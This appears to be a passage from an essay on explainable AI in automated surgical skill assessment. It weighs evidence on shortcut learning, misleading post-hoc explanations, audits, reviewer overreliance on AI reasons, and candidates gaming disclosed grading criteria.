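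The researchers also tried TWIX, which trains the model to predict the seconds that raters marked. At USC, in the experience group where the model did worse, the share of low grades that were correct rose by 2% for needle handling. For needle driving, the paper reports a rise of 20% in one place and 32% in another. In the comparison by prostate size, the needle-driving share rose by 19% at USC but by only 1% at St. Antonius, and at Houston Methodist the model did worse than before for some groups.

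TWIX improved the worst group's underskilling figure for needle handling at USC by 3.0%. Adding medium-skill clips to the training data improved it by 3.7%, and pretraining on unlabelled surgical video improved it by 7.7%. But both of these alternatives worsened the opposite error, in which poor work gets a high grade, by about 7%, while TWIX improved it by 4%. An assessing body should care about that error at least as much as about underskilling, because it harms patients.

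### Shortcuts that nobody suspected

An explanation can expose a shortcut only if someone recognises the shortcut. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested how often people do. They trained image classifiers on data with a planted cue (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background). To confirm that a model depended on the cue, they added it to images that lacked it and checked that the model reclassified at least 85% of them into the class associated with the cue.

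They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some of the participants were warned about possible cues. None of the three kinds of explanation helped unwarned participants detect that a model depended on a cue. Only one kind helped those who were warned, a method that measures how strongly the output depends on a concept the user names, and it helped only when the cue was visible. Attribution maps also raised false alarms by highlighting a cue in models that did not use it.

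Like the blurred background, a camera's colour balance affects every frame and gives an examiner no particular spot to look at. Real models do learn to use such cues. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) cites a pneumonia detector that relied on markers that differed between hospitals instead of on the lungs.

Defenders of explanations can reply that an auditor should look at thousands of them together. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) describes a way to do this for sound recordings. Software cuts out the segments that explain a classifier's decisions, audio-language models describe them, and another language model lists the concepts that recur. A person then reviews the list. If the moments behind low grades at one hospital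 were repeatedly described as "monitor alarm", a reviewer would probably notice, although no single map would have alerted her.

Explanations can also help to repair a model once someone has found the shortcut. Delzer and Bender compared repair methods on small image datasets with very strong shortcuts, and the methods that use explanations generally did better than those that don't. But most of the methods needed to know which images contained the shortcut cue. Software that groups similar attribution maps often failed to identify those images when the cue was complex or when few images broke the pattern. Surgical datasets are likely to have the same problem. If nearly all the low-skill clips come from one hospital, there will be few high-skill clips from that hospital. It is safer to start by comparing error rates between hospitals and cameras on clips that independent examiners have graded,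 because this doesn't depend on any explanation.

### When the explainer wants the grade to stand

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) considers what happens when the people giving an explanation and the people receiving it want different things, so that one side may have a reason to mislead the other. Engineers debugging a model and surgeons coaching their own trainees want the explanation to be right. A bank that has refused a loan wants the refusal to stand, and an assessing body that has failed a candidate is in much the same position.

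A candidate may use an explanation to contest her grade, so the examining body benefits from giving one that leaves her nothing to contest. People who deal with each other repeatedly can punish a false explanation by withdrawing their trust, but a candidate who takes an examination once cannot.

Bordt and colleagues argue that many explanations fit the same output. They applied four standard explanation methods to one model's result for one person and got four clearly different accounts of which measurements mattered. In a set of German credit records, they found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person. Explanations also vary with the choice of model. On diabetes data, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of cases, yet their SHAP explanations could differ even for a patient on whom they agreed. An owner could therefore choose whichever of two equally accurate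 models gives the more convenient reasons.

The remaining premise is that the person receiving the explanations cannot tell which one is true. On a breast cancer dataset, the SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of the same classifier trained on random labels. Researchers have also shown that the owner of a biased model can produce post-hoc explanations that hide the bias. Bordt and colleagues conclude that in a dispute such explanations are at best trivial and at worst harmful, because they can make an arbitrary decision look objective.

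The premise about incentives is weaker for some assessing bodies than for others. A surgical board answers to hospitals and patients as well as to candidates, and it has a reason to avoid failing good surgeons. A software supplier whose contract depends on its scores, as in the Houston case, has less reason to admit a fault.

Bordt and colleagues also claim that a complicated model has no unique true reason for its output. The claim is correct but incomplete, because several explanations can be true at once, each answering a different question. One question is whether two grasps would have changed the grade, another is how far the candidate's time moved her score from last year's average, and both have answers. The owner's power lies mainly in choosing the question. Fixing the method and settings in advance removes most of that power, and the commitments of Yadav and colleagues could enforce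 this. It still matters who fixes the method and settings and who chose the model.

### How much an outside audit can do

Bordt and colleagues argue that an independent auditor with access to the model does not need its owner's explanations, because she can submit her own test cases and look for bias in the decisions. Even with the source code and the training data, she could rule out a badly implemented explanation method but could not tell which of several reasonable explanations was correct. Thoroughly examining a large team's system would also take more staff than most auditors have.

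Their answer is convincing for bias between groups, which an auditor can measure in the grades, but less convincing for a single appeal. A candidate who hears that the model treats hospitals equally learns nothing about her own clip, whereas she could dispute a specific statement such as "four grasps, at 3, 9, 16 and 24 seconds". If an audit established that such statements normally match what the model used, the explanation would not be redundant.

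A model's owner can manipulate an audit that consists only of queries, but *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) argues that an auditor with her own labelled data can limit how much unfairness the owner hides. For surgical grading, that data would be a private set of clips that independent examiners have already graded.

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission and publish a bias audit. *Null Compliance* (2024) points out that these audits measure only whether outcomes differ by race and gender. Such an audit would have missed SAIS's gaps by experience and prostate size, and it would not have examined the model's explanations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", citing mishandled complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's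 *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). An outside audit therefore solves the problem only if the auditor has real access, tests the reasons as well as the grades, and answers to someone who will act on the findings.

### Reviewers who accept wrong answers

A biased model can mislead the people who review its output, so having an examiner review every grade may not make checkable explanations unnecessary. In a randomised experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023, 457 hospital clinicians judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. A sound AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when they also saw maps of what the model had used in the chest X-ray. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without the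 maps and by 9.1 with them.

The 2.3-point difference between the last two figures could easily be chance. Its 95% interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the maps may have helped somewhat, but not enough to undo the damage. Yet the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes maps that visibly showed the bias by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A faithful explanation that exposes a shortcut is of little use if busy reviewers don't see what it means.

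The closest parallel to an examiner comes from teaching. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether a tutor had praised a pupil effectively. GPT-4 gave them a grade, which was right 80% of the time. The tutors accepted 66% of its wrong grades when they saw the grade alone, 75% when they also saw a written reason, and 65% when they saw the relevant words highlighted. Across both groups, written reasons clearly increased the acceptance of wrong grades, but highlighting did not. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed overall accuracy. The tutors took about 10 seconds per item with a written reason and 6 without.

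How easily an explanation misleads people may depend partly on their familiarity with AI. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports an experiment in which people without AI experience switched to a wrong suggestion 73.3% of the time when it came with a text explanation. People with AI experience did so 36.9% of the time with text explanations, but 59.0% of the time with bar charts. Examiners trained to distrust fluent prose might therefore still be misled by charts.

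Agreement between two parts of a system can be just as persuasive. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that assessed both the photographs and the specifications. By design, the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed. When they agreed, people overrode 25.0% of the AI's wrong answers if they could see the agreement, compared with 37.5% if they saw only the combined answer. Showing people that the assessments disagreed had no effect. An examiner who sees that the video and motion models both rate a performance as low skill could also put too much trust in their agreement, especially if both models learned from the same examiners' labels.

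More accurate reviewers may gain little from explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a map raised it to 88.5%, but this further increase was not statistically significant.

### Coaching with an explanation

Trainees also act on the reasons they are given, and explanations should work best in coaching because it is cooperative. *Explainable AI for Automated User-specific Feedback in Surgical Skill Acquisition* (Gomez, Seenivasan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12 medical students who closed wounds on a practice board. Software tracked their hands and measured how far the hand was turned and the distance between thumb and index finger during each of five gestures. Five experts performed the same task to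 provide a standard for comparison.

After the first of two sessions, half the students watched videos of an expert placing a whole suture. The others saw short clips of the gestures in which they differed most from the experts, each with a sentence saying which hand measurement was too high or too low. The researchers calculated each student's gap as

gap = |student's value − experts' average| / experts' average

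Between the second and fourth attempts, the gap shrank by an average of 0.46 in the group with explanations and grew by 0.55 in the video group. With so few students, a difference of this size could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.254). A rough 95% interval for the explanations' effect on the gap runs from a reduction of 2.9 to an increase of 0.9. Both groups became more confident, and they rated their understanding of the feedback equally.

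The experiment therefore does not establish whether explanations work better than video, partly because it was so small. The measure may also have added noise, because it divides differences by an expert average. A hand held sideways scores close to zero for orientation, and when the expert average is near zero, a small difference becomes a huge gap. The software also measured distances in the flat image, without depth.

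A more basic limitation is that Gomez and colleagues measured success by the same quantities the feedback mentioned. A student who moved her thumb further from her finger would have closed the gap even if her sutures were no better.

### Practising for the stated reason

Any candidate who learns why she failed will try to change that thing, which can be a problem when the stated reason is only a sign of skill. Kiyasseh and colleagues use one criterion that avoids this problem and one that doesn't. They count smooth needle driving as skilled because it is less likely to injure tissue, so a candidate who learns to drive the needle smoothly has improved something that matters to patients. They also count repositioning the needle only a few times as skilled, because it indicates dexterity and intent, but it can stop indicating them once candidates deliberately try to reposition less.

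Operating time is even more vulnerable to gaming. *RICA2* (2024) notes that in a public collection of 101 videos of cataract surgery, the length of the operation is a good predictor of whether the surgeon is an expert or a novice. Suppose that 50 experts and 50 novices take a test, and 40 of the experts but only 10 of the novices finish quickly, so a surgeon who finishes quickly has an 80% chance of being an expert. Suppose the assessing body then publishes this reason, and 30 of the slow novices learn to rush, which is a dangerous habit. Now 40 experts and 40 novices finish quickly, so speed no longer distinguishes them.

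The table applies the same reasoning to several explanations that a candidate might receive.

| Stated reason | Easiest way to satisfy it | Does her skill improve? |
|---|---|---|
| "You pushed the needle unevenly through the tissue" | Push it smoothly | Yes |
| "You grasped the needle four times" | Keep the first grip, good or bad | Only if the grade also covers angle and depth |
| "The operation took too long" | Rush | Not unless the grade also covers the quality of the work |
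| "Your hand was turned further than an expert's" | Copy the expert's angle | Perhaps, if the angle helps to place the suture |

Disclosing the reason for a grade is harmless when the easiest way to satisfy it is to get better at the task. No one objects when a learner driver practises checking her mirrors because the examiner looks for it. Disclosure causes trouble when candidates can satisfy the reason more easily without improving, and nothing else in the grade prevents this. Hiding the reason would not solve the problem, since candidates talk and coaches guess, and it would deprive honest candidates of useful advice. Instead, the assessing body can grade the neglected qualities too, and check every year whether the disclosed measurement still agrees with examiners' judgements of the whole performance.

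All this assumes that the stated reason is the real reason for the grade. Bordt and colleagues remark that a false explanation will not help anyone do better next time. Reasons that a language model writes after grading are especially risky because they read like a surgeon's advice. A false reason may still, by luck, lead the candidate to practise something worthwhile.

### Is an uncheckable reason worse than none?

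The experiments on reviewers allow a rough test. Let a be the share of the model's grades that are right, u the rise in acceptance of right grades when a reason comes with them, and v the rise in acceptance of wrong ones. The change in the share of correct decisions is

a · u − (1 − a) · v

For the trained tutors in Chen and colleagues' experiment, v was 9 percentage points, and their overall accuracy implies that u was about 5. With a model that was right 80% of the time, the written reasons brought a small gain:

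0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 9 = 2.2

An appeal is different because candidates mostly contest grades that they believe are wrong. If half the contested grades really are wrong, the same reasons do harm:

0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 9 = −2

The gain in accuracy was within chance, so these numbers only illustrate how one explanation could make routine marking slightly better and appeals worse. The tutors could also read the praise and judge each reason for themselves, which a reviewer cannot do with "her movements were hesitant". Earlier work that Mishra and colleagues cite found that even explanations with no content can increase trust.

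A candidate who is given no reason for her grade at least knows that she has not had an answer. A plausible reason that she cannot check may persuade her to drop an appeal she would have won. Still, a reason on file commits the assessing body to a statement that an auditor can later test against the model. A coach can also treat an unverified reason as a suggestion, try it for an afternoon and drop it if nothing improves.

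The claim is therefore too broad for coaching and for routine marking with an accurate model, but reasonable for appeals. A body that owes candidates an explanation under the GDPR cannot avoid the problem by saying nothing. It can have the examiner regrade an appealed clip blind, and then give her something to inspect. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment in which explanations raised trust in both right and wrong AI answers, while clickable sources helped people accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones. For the needle clip, the nearest equivalent would be four links, each opening the video at a supposed grasp.
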